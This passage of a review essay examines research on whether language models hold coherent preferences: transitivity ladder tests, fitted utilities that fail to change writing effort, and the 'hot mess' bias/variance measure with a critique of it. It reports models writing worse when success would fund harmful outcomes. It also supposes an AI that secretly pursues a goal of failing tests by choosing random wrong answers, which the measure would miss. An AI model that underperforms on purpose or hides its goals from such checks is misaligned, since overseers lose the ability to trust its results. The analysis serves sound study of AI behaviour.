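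A mixture of rankings can also produce the same choices as a preferential gap. If the person choosing between accounting and music picked one end of their range of weights at random for each decision, they would choose as someone with a gap does. Chawla and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with gaps, but their experiment wasn't designed to find them.

Some of the circles are in answers about facts rather than values. In the largest group of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the populations of 50 cities, Denver ranked 41st. In two smaller groups it ranked third, nearly level with New York. Denver is actually the 19th-largest city in the country. This inconsistency seems to come from confusion about a fact, and unstable beliefs could likewise make answers about outcomes inconsistent. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish several rankings from noise that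 affects several items together, and that nobody has yet checked the inferred rankings against the networks' internal workings.

### A ladder of slightly better options

If a model prefers a generator to a kayak, it should also prefer a better generator to the kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying one property. The seven versions formed a ladder, which might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. They then used GPT-5.5 to check that each step was an improvement, and kept 100 of 146 ladders.

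The researchers compared every rung of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking the model about each pair 20 times. This gave a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one rung to the next. Rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% would pass, but the curve would fail if the fifth rate were 45%. A large enough fall violates transitivity, because the model prefers the ordinary generator to the kayak and the good generator to the ordinary one, but the kayak to the good generator.

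On average, 59.5% of curves passed. The table shows the pass rates for the models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (writing out their thinking before answering).

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
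| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 a lot, helped two other models slightly and made GLM-4.5 worse. Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that *Utility Engineering* overstated how coherent models are, and that coherence doesn't simply emerge as models become more capable.

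The pass rate is strict in one way and lenient in another. It is strict because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. Preferential gaps can also make a curve fail. Suppose a model has a gap between the kayak and the three middle rungs, and chooses between them at random with equal probability. Its win rates on those rungs will all be near 50%, but about three times in four they will drop from one rung to the next at least once. The curve will then fail although the model has violated only completeness. This probably explains few of the actual failures, since most win rates were close to 0% or 100% and the temperature was zero.

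The measure is lenient because a flat curve passes. For example, a model that would take the kayak over any generator has a win rate of 0% on every rung, and so passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average curve was nearly flat. With reasoning, only 58% of its curves had a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. Its score may therefore partly reflect comparisons in which the quality of the generator made no difference to its choice.

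When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, did so 91% of the time, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning did so 99% of the time. Capability seems to help on this easier test, which fits Mazeika and colleagues' results. The models rank a good generator above an ordinary one, but they apply that ranking less reliably when the alternative is something else entirely, which is the kind of comparison a utility function is meant for.

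### Preferences that don't motivate

An AI could answer every question about its preferences consistently and still not act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities in four domains. Three were about saving different numbers of people of various religions, people from various countries, or animals of various species, and the fourth was about political policies.

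The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. In the religion domain, however, each model's three favourite outcomes all saved 1,000 people and its three least favourite all saved one, so a function based mostly on the number of lives saved would predict many of the choices. For policies, which involve no such counts, the average was still 92.1%. As in *Utility Engineering*, these figures are evidence of completeness and transitivity among certain outcomes, but the method could hide gaps, because the temperature was zero and the researchers counted any answer other than "A" or "B" as half a vote for each option.

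Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models a reason to work hard. A prompt asked for an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the result was judged the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which didn't see the promised outcomes, compared the two pieces of writing. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties.

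The researchers made three other comparisons to check that the prompts could affect quality and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version won, excluding ties.

| Versions compared | First version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to make a great effort, or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
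| "You are world-class" at the task, or "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking the models to try hard clearly improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred did so in none. Larger differences in utility had no effect either, and the models wrote no better to save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before they wrote essays didn't change the result.

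An agent that maximised these fitted utilities in everything it did would write better for a prize it valued, as long as it believed in the prize and thought that effort would help. The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so they took some account of the promised consequences. Training to refuse harmful requests could explain the worse writing without any general concern for outcomes. The simplest reading is that the fitted utilities describe how the models answer questions about preferences but don't determine how hard they work.

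Preferences may still affect other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, though naming a painting is closer to stating a preference than to acting on one.

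These results also don't show how the strongest models would behave. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost. The most advanced models in Ajayi and colleagues' main experiment were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which later models have overtaken. *Utility Engineering* covers only models from early 2025 or earlier.

### Errors that follow no pattern

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey resembles chaosmage's comparison of humans with cats and earthworms and has a similar weakness, since it measures only how coherent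 things seem to people.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tried to measure the effect directly in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12 half the time and 14 the other half averages 13, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1. Its average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, the sum of the two. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9.

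The paper calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". This ratio is 0.1 for the first model, which keeps making much the same mistake, and 1 for the second, whose mistakes cancel out. Hägele and colleagues link bias to the danger that an AI will consistently pursue the wrong goal, and variance to failures more like industrial accidents.

The researchers measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In all of them, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also divided the attempts at each science question and each repair into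 a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts succeeded about as often, but their errors were less consistent. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency, because long arguments may be able to support more of a question's wrong answers than short ones can.

Scale had mixed effects on consistency. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones when the questions were easy, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or slightly less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that takes steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As they made these networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

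The measure can also rise simply because a model improves, as when it starts to pass tests it used to fail every time. In the software tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each repair passed. For a single test that a model passes with probability p, the average error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so the error-incoherence on that test equals the pass rate. A model that always fails the test scores 0, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 0.9. With many tests, the overall score is an average of the pass rates that gives more weight to tests the model often fails.

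In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made the broader objection that variance as a share of error isn't what people usually mean by incoherence. If a model has a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, nearly all its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors and could still pursue a harmful goal effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as highly coherent by this measure. RobertM also argued that most of the experiments showed consistency staying the same or rising with model size, and that the paper and the blog post about it emphasised the exceptions.

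In a reply below the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the measure "error incoherence", describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and say they care mainly about what errors look like rather than how often they occur. They still hold that future failures may look more like accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They say that a model's secret, consistent pursuit of such a goal would show up as bias.

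That last claim depends on whether the hidden goal requires one particular answer. Suppose an AI's goal is to fail a test with four options per question, and it picks one of the three wrong options at random each time. If we write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, its squared error is 2, of which 4/3 is squared bias and 2/3 is variance. A third of its error therefore counts as incoherence, although the AI achieves its goal every time. An expected utility maximiser may choose at random among options with equal expected utility, and the measure can't distinguish this from confusion. The measure also doesn't test any of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and it can't detect preferential gaps because it compares answers with a target instead of eliciting preferences.

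Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model moves from one state to the next as it writes, and systems that steadily optimise one fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that do this. RobertM's post includes the reply that systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet training reliably produces them. The outcome depends on how hard training pushes towards a given kind of system, and AI companies are pushing hard for systems that can complete long tasks.

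The finding about long tasks is still useful to anyone who relies on such systems, because it suggests where they will be least predictable. One remedy is to average several attempts. In an experiment with o4-mini on the science questions, averaging the probabilities from E attempts divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. In the example where the right answer is 10, averaging nine attempts by the second model would cut its variance from 9 to 1, while the first model would still be wrong by about 3. But averaging requires repeated attempts, and many actions can't be undone and tried again.
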